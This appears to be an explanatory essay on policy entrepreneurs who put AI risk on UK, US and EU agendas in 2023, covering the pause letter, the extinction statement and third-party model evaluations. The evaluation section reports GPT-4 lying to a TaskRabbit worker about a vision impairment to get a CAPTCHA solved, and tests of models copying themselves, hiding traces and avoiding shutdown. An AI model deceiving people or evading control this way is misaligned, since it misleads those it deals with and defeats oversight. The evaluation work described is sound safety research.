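# Policy entrepreneurs and AI risk in 2023: who put it on government agendas, and how

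## What a policy entrepreneur does and how influence can be tested

A policy entrepreneur is a person or organization that invests time, money or reputation in getting a government to adopt a particular policy. The American political scientist John Kingdon popularized the term in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), in which he tried to explain why the US federal government takes up some subjects and not others. Policy entrepreneurs can work almost anywhere, including in a minister's private office, a university, a lobby group or a charity. In *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?*, Mintrom (2019) quotes Kingdon's view that their defining trait is a "willingness to invest their resources" in the hope of a later return, much as a business founder does. Mintrom thinks an organization can also be a policy entrepreneur, provided it consistently trains and supports staff who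 promote new policies.

In 2023 policy entrepreneurs helped move the risks of the most capable AI systems onto the agendas of the UK, the US, the EU and an international summit. Public attention to AI had already risen sharply. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT for free on 30 November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023. GPT-4, a more capable model, followed on 14 March. OpenAI reported that it scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom tenth.

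An advocate can win this sort of attention without getting a policy adopted. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) uses "adoption" only for the point at which a government chooses one idea over its competitors and formally makes it public policy. Kingdon similarly distinguished the subjects that officials are paying attention to from the shorter list of subjects they are about to decide on.

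### Three streams and a window

Kingdon drew on 247 interviews that he and his colleagues conducted in the late 1970s with people in and around the federal government, and on 23 case studies in health and transport. He described policymaking as three flows of activity that run largely apart from one another. His findings did not fit the textbook picture, in which officials notice a problem, draw up options, compare them and choose the best.

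He called the first of these the problem stream. Many bad conditions persist for decades without anyone in government treating them as problems. A condition becomes a problem when people come to believe that government should do something about it. Statistics, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme can lead them to believe this. The policy stream consists of worked-out proposals. Civil servants, academics and analysts in interest groups propose ideas, criticize them, combine them and drop most of them. Kingdon compared this process to evolution in a primeval soup. The politics stream covers elections, changes of administration, pressure campaigns and the national mood.

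A policy window is a short period in which a proposal has an unusually good chance of adoption. Some windows open on schedule, with a budget or the renewal of a law, and others open because of a crash or a surprise election result. A window can close because officials feel they have dealt with the matter, because they fail to get action and give up, because the people who cared change jobs, or because nobody had a usable proposal. The main job of Kingdon's entrepreneurs is coupling, his term for joining a problem, a proposal and a receptive political moment.

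Advocates have to develop a proposal before anyone asks for it and then look for a problem to attach it to, because good proposals take years to develop and attention shifts within weeks. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney 2018) quotes Kingdon's point that by the time a window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch."

Few proposals last long enough to be useful in this way, and Kingdon set out what separates the survivors:

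- Technical feasibility: someone has worked out how officials would carry the proposal out, and specialists believe that it would do what its backers want.
- Fit with values: the proposal sits comfortably with what most specialists in the field think government should do.
- Tolerable cost: the budget can bear it.
- Likely acceptance: specialists expect that the public will go along with it and that elected politicians will support it.

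The last two are forecasts. Specialists drop or rewrite ideas that they think politicians would refuse, often without asking any politician, so a proposal can fail years before it would reach a minister. Advocates can also change the forecasts through what Kingdon called "softening up", which means using speeches, papers and hearings to get colleagues and the public used to an idea that at first seemed strange.

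### What entrepreneurs bring to the work

Kingdon named three resources for a policy entrepreneur. The first, a claim to a hearing, is necessary and can rest on expertise, the ability to speak for a group such as an industry association, or a position with authority to decide. The second, political connections or negotiating skill, helps. The third is persistence, which he thought was probably the most important because most would-be advocates stop after one paper or one meeting.

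Much of the later research examines how entrepreneurs use these resources. Mintrom groups their strategies under five headings: framing the problem, using and expanding networks, working with coalitions, leading by example and scaling up. The findings on networks are the most specific. In work on American state politics that he summarizes, Mintrom and Sandra Vergari found that contacts in other jurisdictions helped entrepreneurs get a legislature to consider an idea, while contacts in and around their own government mattered for getting it passed.

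Leading by example means building a small working version of a policy before asking government to adopt it. American foundations paid for pilot schemes in health insurance, school vouchers and early childhood education. The pilots gave legislators information about cost and practicality that argument could not, and made it less risky for cautious politicians to support the policies. Mintrom's main example of coalition building is Robert Klein, a property developer who led the campaign for Proposition 71, the 2004 California ballot measure that funded stem cell research. Klein mostly persuaded existing groups to work together instead of creating new ones, and universities that stood to gain from the money helped draft the measure.

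Cairney puts more weight on the limits of policymakers' attention. Ministers cannot read most of what reaches them, and more evidence may only give them more to ignore. He separates uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about an agreed problem, from ambiguity, the existence of several ways to describe the problem. Research can reduce uncertainty, but ambiguity ends only when one description prevails, and policymakers then ask for evidence that bears on it. Tobacco control campaigners had strong science, but they also spoke of harm to children, put a monetary cost on smoking and called it an epidemic. An advocate whose description prevails has shaped which experts and departments will matter afterwards.

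How much one person can influence policy depends on the size of the political system. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs in Washington to surfers waiting for a big wave, which suggests that outcomes there depend mostly on conditions they don't control. Cairney, reviewing later studies, finds cases in which one actor influenced all three streams, including a Canadian municipality's emergency planning and the London congestion charge. He adds that advocates can save years by importing a proposal that another country or an international body has already developed, or by taking it to a more sympathetic institution. He also warns that policymakers in a hurry often choose a vague solution to an ill-defined problem, and that a broad commitment may never turn into a specific measure.

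Nicole Herweg, Nikolaos Zahariadis and Reimut Zohlnhöfer, who have revised Kingdon's framework for use outside the US, account for this gap by splitting the policy window in two. An agenda window is an advocate's chance to get a proposal taken seriously. A later decision window is the chance to get it enacted, largely by finding a majority through concessions and package deals. They also turn Kingdon's remarks on resources into a testable hypothesis that entrepreneurs with better access to the central decision-makers and more persistence should succeed more often when a window is open.

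### The trouble with hindsight

All of this research has the weakness that a historian who looks for the person behind an adopted policy will find one, because popular ideas always have advocates and some of them are easy to see. Kingdon and his colleagues judged entrepreneurs very or somewhat important in 15 of their 23 cases and unimportant in only three. Entrepreneurs could have driven those policies, but it could equally be that policy windows attracted them and that governments would have made the same decisions with other people involved.

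Mintrom's examples make this worse. He illustrates the qualities of good entrepreneurs with John F. Kennedy, Barack Obama, Gandhi, Martin Luther King and Klein, who by his account all got a good part of what they wanted. Ambition and tenacity may well have helped them, but without a comparison group of ambitious, tenacious people who failed, readers can't tell whether these qualities raise the odds of success or are just common among people who try. Definitions can contain the same mistake. Cairney describes entrepreneurs as people with the knowledge, power, tenacity and luck to exploit key opportunities, and anyone who fits that description has nearly succeeded already. Kingdon defines entrepreneurs by what they invest, which is safer because a person who spends ten years on a proposal that no government wants still counts.

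Stone (2019), in *Transnational Policy Entrepreneurs and the Cultivation of Influence*, objects that the literature can make the entrepreneur look too "heroic" by concentrating on individuals in national settings. Mintrom accepts much of this and stresses that teams do the work. Crediting a team is more accurate, but it still leaves open whether the same outcome would have occurred without the team.

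The people involved are also poor judges of who had influence. Advocates want credit, and their funders want to hear that the money had an effect. Opponents have a reason to exaggerate too, because a story about a small group capturing a government is more useful to them than one about ministers changing their minds. So when both sides agree that someone was powerful, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

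### Four tests of influence

Political scientists who study single cases often use process tracing. They reconstruct the sequence of events, list the rival explanations and check for the traces each would have left. Stephen Van Evera and, after him, David Collier classified these checks by how much they prove. A true explanation has to pass a hoop test, but passing is not enough to prove it. For example, a suspect who was in another city did not commit the murder, but being in the right city does not prove guilt. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing it proves little, since most murderers are not found holding the weapon.

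Applied to a policy entrepreneur, this reasoning yields four tests:

1. The proposal existed before the window opened.
2. The advocate had access to the decision-makers before they decided.
3. The official text carries the advocate's ideas or wording.
4. The decision would have been unlikely without the advocate.

The test of prior existence is a hoop test, which can rule out a claim of influence but cannot confirm it. If an advocate's first paper on a subject appeared after the government announced its policy, the paper did not cause the announcement. Dated documents settle most such disputes. Passing the test is weak evidence of influence, because several people will usually have had similar proposals ready.

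Access is also a hoop test, but a weaker one. Ideas can reach a minister through a newspaper or an intermediary, so the absence of a recorded meeting does not rule out an advocate's influence. A recorded meeting can also mislead, because a minister who has already made up her mind may invite experts who agree with her. An entrepreneur who holds a government post passes the test trivially, so it is more informative to look at who chose that person and whether the policy was already in place at the time.

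Textual overlap can come close to a smoking gun, depending on how distinctive the text is. A simple formula makes this precise. Write H for the claim that the advocate supplied an idea and E for the appearance of that idea in the official text. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × [P(E if H is true) ÷ P(E if H is false)]

Suppose H starts at a probability of 50%, and a supplied phrase would reach the final text 60% of the time. If the phrase is so unusual that officials would have come up with it independently only 10% of the time, the ratio is 6 and the probability of H rises to about 86%. If the phrase was already common and would have appeared 50% of the time anyway, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises only to about 55%, even though the overlap in wording is the same. A shared term such as "safety" is therefore almost no evidence for H, while a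 shared numerical threshold or an odd coinage can be strong evidence.

None of this establishes that the advocate made the difference, which is what the fourth test examines. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the advocate, so the evidence has to be indirect. A researcher can look for other people who were ready with the same proposal, compare governments that had the problem but lacked the advocate, or check whether officials were already heading the same way. It helps to ask separately whether the policy would have come, when, and in what form, since an advocate who didn't affect whether it came may still have greatly changed its timing and form. Sometimes several advocates are each enough to bring about a decision. Each then fails the test alone, because the decision would have happened without them, even though together they caused it. This was probably common in 2023,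 when there were so many advocates.

Kingdon's material includes an example from American health policy. Paul Ellwood, a physician in Minneapolis, argued in the late 1960s that doctors should earn a fixed annual fee for keeping patients well instead of a payment for each treatment. In early February 1970 he met officials of the federal health department, who were under pressure over the rising cost of public health programmes, and proposed that the government promote what he called "health maintenance organizations". President Nixon endorsed them in a message to Congress in February 1971 and signed the Health Maintenance Organization Act in December 1973.

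Ellwood passes the test of prior existence, since he had worked out the idea before the meeting, and the meeting came a year before the President's message. The textual evidence for his influence is unusually strong, because he had coined the term and Congress put it in the title of the law. The counterfactual test is harder for him to pass, because some federal support for prepaid medical plans was plausible without him. Such plans had existed for decades, Kaiser Permanente in California being the best known, and an administration that wanted to restrain costs without national health insurance had few other options. Congress also added requirements on benefits and enrolment that went well beyond his market-minded design. A fair reading is that Ellwood supplied the name and the argument for the policy and probably made it happen sooner, but the evidence that he caused the policy as a whole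 is much weaker.

### Main events, November 2022 to December 2023

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.
- 29 March 2023: The UK government publishes its white paper on AI regulation.
- 24 April 2023: The UK government announces a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million.
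- 1 May 2023: *The New York Times* reports that the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton has left Google.
- 4 May 2023: Vice President Kamala Harris meets the heads of four AI companies at the White House.
- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, testifies before a US Senate subcommittee.
- 24 May 2023: Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
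- 7 June 2023: The UK government announces that it will host a summit on AI safety.
- 14 June 2023: The European Parliament adopts its negotiating position on the EU AI Act.
- 18 June 2023: The UK government names Ian Hogarth as chair of its taskforce.
- 18 July 2023: The UN Security Council holds its first meeting on AI.
- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
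- 25 July 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei testify before a US Senate subcommittee.
- 13 September 2023: The US Senate holds the first of its AI Insight Forums.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- 1 November 2023: Harris announces a US AI Safety Institute.
- 1–2 November 2023: The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU endorse the Bletchley Declaration.
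- 2 November 2023: The UK government launches its AI Safety Institute.
- 8 December 2023: Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council reach a provisional agreement on the EU AI Act.

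## The pause letter and the extinction statement

Two nonprofits published short public statements on AI risk in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute called for a six-month halt in training the largest models, which no government or leading developer carried out. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which requested no specific action. Politicians used both statements, mostly to support things they were already doing.

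### A six-month halt

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for a public, verifiable pause that covered every major developer, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Companies and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Existing products could stay on the market, and most AI research could continue.

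The letter also had a list of measures for policymakers to work on in parallel:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar tools that help people tell synthetic media from real
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for research on AI safety
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

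The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign. They included Elon Musk, whose foundation was a major donor to the institute, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The institute's list of prominent signatories includes three DeepMind researchers but no chief executive of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic.

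The letter is dated 22 March but became public on 28 March, after someone shared the embargoed text on social media. Anyone could add a name, so the list grew fast. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and the institute had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The open list also let pranksters sign for other people, including Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, as PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* recounts. The institute then began checking new names.

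Critics also found the letter's central demand unclear. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4 (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Sam Altman of OpenAI complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The institute answered that regulators could measure power by the amount of computation used in a training run and set a limit on that amount. This was workable, but the letter specified no amount, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it had used for GPT-4. The pause was not yet a finished proposal by Kingdon's standard of technical feasibility.

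The companies' incentives were a bigger obstacle. The institute believed that the labs would like a pause but feared losing ground to competitors, and that a joint public commitment would remove that fear. That may have been right, but a company that signed before its rivals would have risked losing ground to them, and the institute had no way to bind the others.

### How officials and legislators answered

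UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, responded within days. According to the institute, UNESCO used the letter to press its member states to move faster on its existing AI ethics principles. In the same week the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a nonprofit whose president had signed the letter, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The institute listed this complaint as part of the momentum for action, but the letter probably didn't prompt it, because the two were only days apart.

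Twelve members of the European Parliament, all working on the EU AI Act, gave the fullest reply. They came from across the main party groups and included Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, the two members leading the negotiations on the law. They published their letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI* (European Parliament, 2023), on Monday 17 April, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit*. They wrote that they shared some of the institute's concerns but rejected its "more alarmist statements". They agreed with what they called its core message, the need for "significant political attention".

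The members did not endorse a moratorium, which had been the institute's central demand, but asked instead for attention to AI. They proposed rules within the AI Act for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses, and a global summit on AI. They asked Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and President Biden to convene the summit, and the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, a forum of senior officials, to draft an agenda.

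The members named the institute's letter in their text, so it clearly reached them and gave them an occasion to write. The evidence that it influenced them further is weak. Tudorache and Benifei had already proposed obligations for general-purpose AI in mid-March, before the letter appeared, and the institute had not asked for a summit. The members also cited the arrival of powerful AI in public use and its rapid improvement over the previous year as a reason to rethink the law, so ChatGPT alone could have led them to the same conclusions.

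Neither von der Leyen nor Biden called the summit. When the Trade and Technology Council met in Sweden at the end of May, officials instead promised a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies. On 7 June, the UK government announced a summit. Its resemblance to the members' request is too general to show that the government took the idea from them, since an international meeting is among the first things any politician would suggest for a cross-border problem.

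Altman addressed the proposed pause when he testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May. He said OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, and had no plans to train a successor in the next six months. He thought the letter framed the issue wrongly, and that audits and safety standards that a model must pass mattered more than a pause of fixed length.

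### Twenty-two words

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety released its one-sentence statement, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Musk and Wozniak did not sign, nor did anyone in Meta's leadership.

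The Center for AI Safety confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and so avoided the embarrassment of false names. It also planned the order in which it asked people, as its director, Dan Hendrycks, explained in *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He had a sense of who would sign before anyone else had, who would want to see two or three friends on the list, and who would need to see seven. He worked through them in that order over about a month, and he thought that a single email to everyone would have failed completely.

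An example shows why the order could matter so much. Suppose that one of ten candidates will sign an empty list, another will sign once it has one name, another once it has two, and so on up to nine. An organizer who approaches them in that order gets ten signatures, but writing to all ten at once gets only one, because each of them sees an empty list. The candidates hold the same opinions in both cases, so the length of the list depends on the organizer's skill as well as on how many people agree.

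Hendrycks first took the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* to a few well-known scientists, among them Hinton, who had just left Google. Employees at several of the major labs then signed too. Hendrycks told Roose that many people in the field had voiced such worries only in private, and he called the statement a "coming-out" for some industry leaders. One aim given in its preamble is to create "common knowledge". People who take the risk seriously would learn that others do too and that everyone now knows this, which makes it easier to speak.

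The center left out remedies on purpose. Hendrycks said a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message, and he told *Fortune* that in a longer text "people might object to small details." He hoped others would now think about policy. In Kingdon's terms, the center worked on the problem stream and left the policy stream to others. The effort also resembles what Kingdon calls "softening up," because the center wrote in *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics* that it wanted to bring extinction risk further into the Overton window, the range of ideas people can voice in politics without seeming extreme.

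The lack of a proposed remedy is also the most likely reason that company heads could sign the extinction statement. A chief executive who endorsed the pause would have had to stop work or explain why not. The one-sentence statement of 30 May committed its signatories to nothing, and rivals signed it together, so no company stood out. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, added a less flattering reason. He thought the statement made the companies' technology sound powerful while leaving their future options open. The executives' signatures don't establish their motives, because someone who sincerely feared extinction and someone who wanted publicity would both have been willing to sign a statement that required so little of them.

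### From the statement to two leaders' speeches

The UK prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". He added that he had stressed to AI companies the week before that guardrails were needed, and that he would raise the subject on his coming visit to the US. The UK government announced its summit during that visit, eight days after the statement came out.

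Downing Street's account of Sunak's meeting with the company heads on 24 May already listed existential threats among the risks discussed, so the published statement did not introduce him to the subject. This weakens the causal link that the sequence suggests. The statement could still have made extinction a safer topic for a prime minister to raise in public, because he could point to Nobel-level scientists and the industry itself. Hendrycks had also been circulating the text for weeks, so its signatories may have made its argument at the meeting before it was published.

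The route to Brussels is easier to document. On 13 September von der Leyen read the center's sentence aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament and attributed it to AI developers, academics and experts. She then proposed a global panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. *Big bang, low bar* lists the president's lectern in the European Parliament, the White House and 10 Downing Street among the unexpected places where existential risk came up before the Bletchley summit.

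Von der Leyen's word-for-word quotation of the statement passes the textual test, but it shows only that the center supplied part of her speech. She took the idea for the panel from elsewhere, because the statement contained no proposal. Its brevity made it easy for a politician to quote in full and left her free to attach whatever policy she preferred.

### Press and public attention

Attention to AI risk rose in 2023, but it is difficult to separate the effect of the two statements from that of ChatGPT. The center's press release cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. That poll came out before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have influenced it. The Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 US adults in the summer of 2023 and found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 38 percent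 in December 2022. Both statements came out between Pew's two surveys, but so did GPT-4 and months of news about chatbots.

Extinction did not dominate the debate everywhere. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to 25 October 2023. Of the 318 articles that mentioned AI, they kept the 74 that were really about it. Three academics divided these among themselves and recorded whether each article's main argument concerned a short-term risk, such as biased facial recognition, a long-term or existential risk, or no risk at all.

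The short-term group contains 31 articles, the long-term group 11, and the group without a risk argument 32. Both short-term and long-term articles became more frequent in 2023, but short-term articles increased more. No politician, nonprofit representative or computer scientist wrote any of the 11 long-term articles, and one mathematician wrote four of them.

The sample is small and comes from one country, and because the coders split the articles, the study has no measure of how often they would have agreed. Opinion pages may differ from news coverage. Still, Sweden is a hard case for the claim that extinction crowded out everything else, because Max Tegmark, the Swedish-born president of the Future of Life Institute, is a familiar voice in its media. Bruinsma and colleagues also summarize research showing that English-language news coverage of generative AI peaked around major technical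 advances and policy debates. Researchers can't readily tell from such peaks whether an advocate or a new product drew the reporters.

### The objection that extinction talk diverts attention

The best-known criticism of the pause letter came from people it had cited. Its first footnote refers to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell warned about the harms of large language models. The four replied on 31 March through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They objected that the letter steered discussion toward imagined "powerful digital minds" and away from harms that companies were already causing: the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They blamed this focus on longtermism, an ethical outlook that gives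 great weight to the far future.

The authors wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them responsible for what their products do. They also agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021, so later government interest in watermarks is poor evidence of the Future of Life Institute's influence.

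Their charge that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is too strong, because the institute had asked for liability rules and had raised concerns about propaganda and job losses. Its staff replied that the two sets of concerns are not mutually exclusive, and pointed to their past support for the EU AI Act and for US action on misleading AI claims. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because an organization can care about both and still draw a minister's limited time toward one.

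*Nature* made a similar complaint in an editorial that June, and the House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, as *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports. The complaint combines two claims. People might worry less about bias or fraud after hearing about extinction, and institutions might move money, staff and legislative time away from these problems.

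Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives make individuals less concerned about present harms. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments, with hypotheses and analysis fixed in advance, on 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, stressed its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe and did not lower concern about present harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate risks than about catastrophe.

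The large samples and random assignment make this good evidence against distraction in individuals, at least after a brief exposure. It doesn't transfer easily to governments, because a parliamentary committee that holds a hearing on one subject has fewer hours left for another, whereas a survey respondent can be very worried about both at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the dispute, also concludes that the experiments count against individual distraction but leave open the question of effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention.

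*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports another experiment, designed to test whether AI experts respond differently to different arguments for AI safety. The experts read a randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a magazine article on AI that left out extinction, and then answered questions. The experiment has little bearing on whether those arguments displace other concerns.

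Evidence on institutions is thinner. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that talk of existential risk shifts governance toward speculative dangers, but they base this on a close reading of three manifestos and do not measure what any government did. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the diversion argument into three claims that critics have to prove: that an effect such as rising investment in AI exists, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it draws effort away from present harms. The second claim looks doubtful for investment, because ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction.

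The main policies of 2023 offer mixed evidence on whether catastrophic risk diverted attention from older concerns. Biden's executive order of October covered civil rights, workers and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities. The European Parliament kept its bans and its rules for high-risk uses when it added obligations for foundation models. Catastrophic risk did not push the older concerns out of either text. Diversion is more plausible at the UK's summit than in legislation, because the organizers deliberately confined the summit to frontier AI and a two-day meeting of ministers has room for few subjects.

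### What the two organizations asked for later

The Future of Life Institute made its central demand stricter in October 2025, when it published a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely, and strong public support for developing it. In 2026 the institute also worked on harms already under way. In March it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to train crisis counsellors and collect reports of harm from AI companion apps, and in September it co-sponsored a forum where ministers called for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons.

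Hendrycks, who had offered no remedy in 2023, later proposed several, which leaned toward national security. In the 2024 podcast, he supported US controls on chip exports. He thought cooperation with China was unlikely to succeed without a catastrophe or a very convincing near miss, and expected coordination to look more like a Western alliance. In 2025 he published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Its main idea, as described in a Lawfare interview with him, is a form of deterrence in which great powers might sabotage each other's AI projects to prevent one of them from gaining dominance or losing control of the technology. Signing the 2023 statement had not committed anyone to this strategy.

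## How third-party model evaluation became a ready proposal

Third-party evaluation, in which a body other than the developer tests what an AI model can do, was closer to a ready policy proposal than the pause letter or the extinction statement. The letter gave no workable measure of which models were too powerful, and the statement proposed no policy. Researchers had tried third-party evaluation on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before the developers released them widely. In May 2023 two papers helped turn the practice into a policy proposal, and in September Anthropic built a safety policy around it. The UK and US governments later set up institutes to do such testing.

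### From a feared capability to a decision

Much of the early work came from ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small American nonprofit. Paul Christiano, who had led research at OpenAI on making language models behave as intended, founded ARC in 2021. Beth Barnes, who had worked on the same problem at DeepMind and OpenAI, led the evaluations team. The team later left ARC and became METR. Barnes co-founded METR and was its head of research when Filan (2024) interviewed her in *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*.

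Evaluators first choose a capability that could lead to serious harm. Barnes's team chose autonomous replication, meaning that a model could copy itself to new servers, obtain money and computing power, and avoid being shut down. Barnes (2023) gave two reasons in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk to an effective altruism conference. Many of the routes to catastrophe that her team considered plausible included this stage, and a model would probably reach it before it could do anything more exotic, such as rapidly improve itself. She conceded that the choice left gaps, because a model that was very bad at acting alone might still give someone good advice on building a biological weapon, or push millions of users toward the same opinion.

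The evaluators then sketch the easiest path to the harm and turn its hardest steps into tasks that would reveal the capability, such as starting a language model on a rented server. The model being tested works on a real computer where possible. Where a step would involve a crime or take weeks, a person makes up a realistic response. A program can check the results of many tasks, but some need a human judge.

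The kind of access evaluators have to a model limits what they can find out. At a minimum, they can send it text and read its replies. With more access, they can compare several versions, including ones with little safety training, or fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of a particular task).

In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview published in June 2023, Barnes said that most of the work goes into elicitation, the attempt to get the model's best performance. A language model alone only produces text, so the evaluators connect it to a short program, known as scaffolding, that carries out the commands it writes, gives it space to reason and lets it pass parts of a job to copies of itself. When the model fails, they adjust the tools or instructions and try again. If it keeps making the same kind of mistake, they may correct the mistake by hand and see whether it then finishes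 the task or gets stuck somewhere else, to estimate how far it is from success.

In her talk, Barnes gave an example of a failure. Her team asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model then among the most capable publicly available, to improve its own scaffolding code. The model sensibly had a copy of itself search a file. The search found nothing, but the copy summarized matches that did not exist. At other times the model deleted the files on its own server. Barnes doubted that fine-tuning could fix so many problems, but she thought it significant that anyone could now list the steps at which a model failed. A few years earlier, the question of whether a language model could replicate itself would hardly have made sense.

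The last two steps are to compare the result with a threshold and decide what follows. In June 2023 Barnes's threshold was whether a model could plausibly replicate itself if no human tried to stop it. A developer whose model crosses the threshold might delay its release, change its training method, restrict access or stop training. Barnes wanted developers to pass an evaluation before training a much larger model as well as before releasing one, because using a model inside the company could be almost as risky as releasing it.

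### The tests on GPT-4 and Claude

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts that month to look for problems. More than 50 people took part, and ARC examined whether the model could gain power and resources on its own. OpenAI described the work in a safety report attached to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which it published with the model in March.

ARC ran GPT-4 as an agent inside scaffolding, gave it a small amount of money and an account with a language model provider, and tested whether it could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included making sensible plans, running a phishing attack on a chosen target, setting up another language model on a new server, hiding traces of its activity and hiring people for small jobs. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at autonomous replication, which OpenAI summarized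 by saying the model was "probably not yet capable" of it.

One episode became much better known than this result. During a test, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. A researcher was operating the web browser on the model's instructions, though readers of the short account could easily picture the model roaming the internet by itself. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out how heavily the model relied on human help but still takes the episode seriously, since a model that can't manage a server may still persuade people to do things for it. Barnes defended the use of a human helper by arguing that other developers were already building browsing tools. OpenAI had released one by the time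 of her interview.

The limits on ARC's access matter more for the main finding. In this first well-known pre-deployment test of its kind, OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of GPT-4 but no ability to fine-tune them, and ARC never had the version that was released. That version could handle longer texts and solved some problems better, and both improvements were relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final model before anyone could reliably judge its risks.

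Less is public about the tests on Claude. Anthropic later wrote that it had worked with ARC to evaluate the autonomous capabilities of a model similar to Claude 2, and that the model fell below its danger threshold. In August 2023, ARC Evals released its first public report, according to *ARC Evals new report*. It describes a method for testing whether AI agents can acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new problems. The team built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks, from finding information in a set of files to running a phishing attack from start to finish.

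The testing was scientifically preliminary, but it was valuable to advocates as a pilot scheme of the kind Mintrom describes. Two of the leading developers had let an outside group test unreleased models and had then released them, which made it hard to claim that such testing was impossible or would ruin a launch.

### A blueprint from inside the field

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published in May 2023, set out the proposal most fully. Its 21 authors included Christiano, Bengio, staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and researchers at two British think tanks. They had tried out the ideas in a discussion session that February, the same month another group held a workshop on testing for dangerous capabilities.

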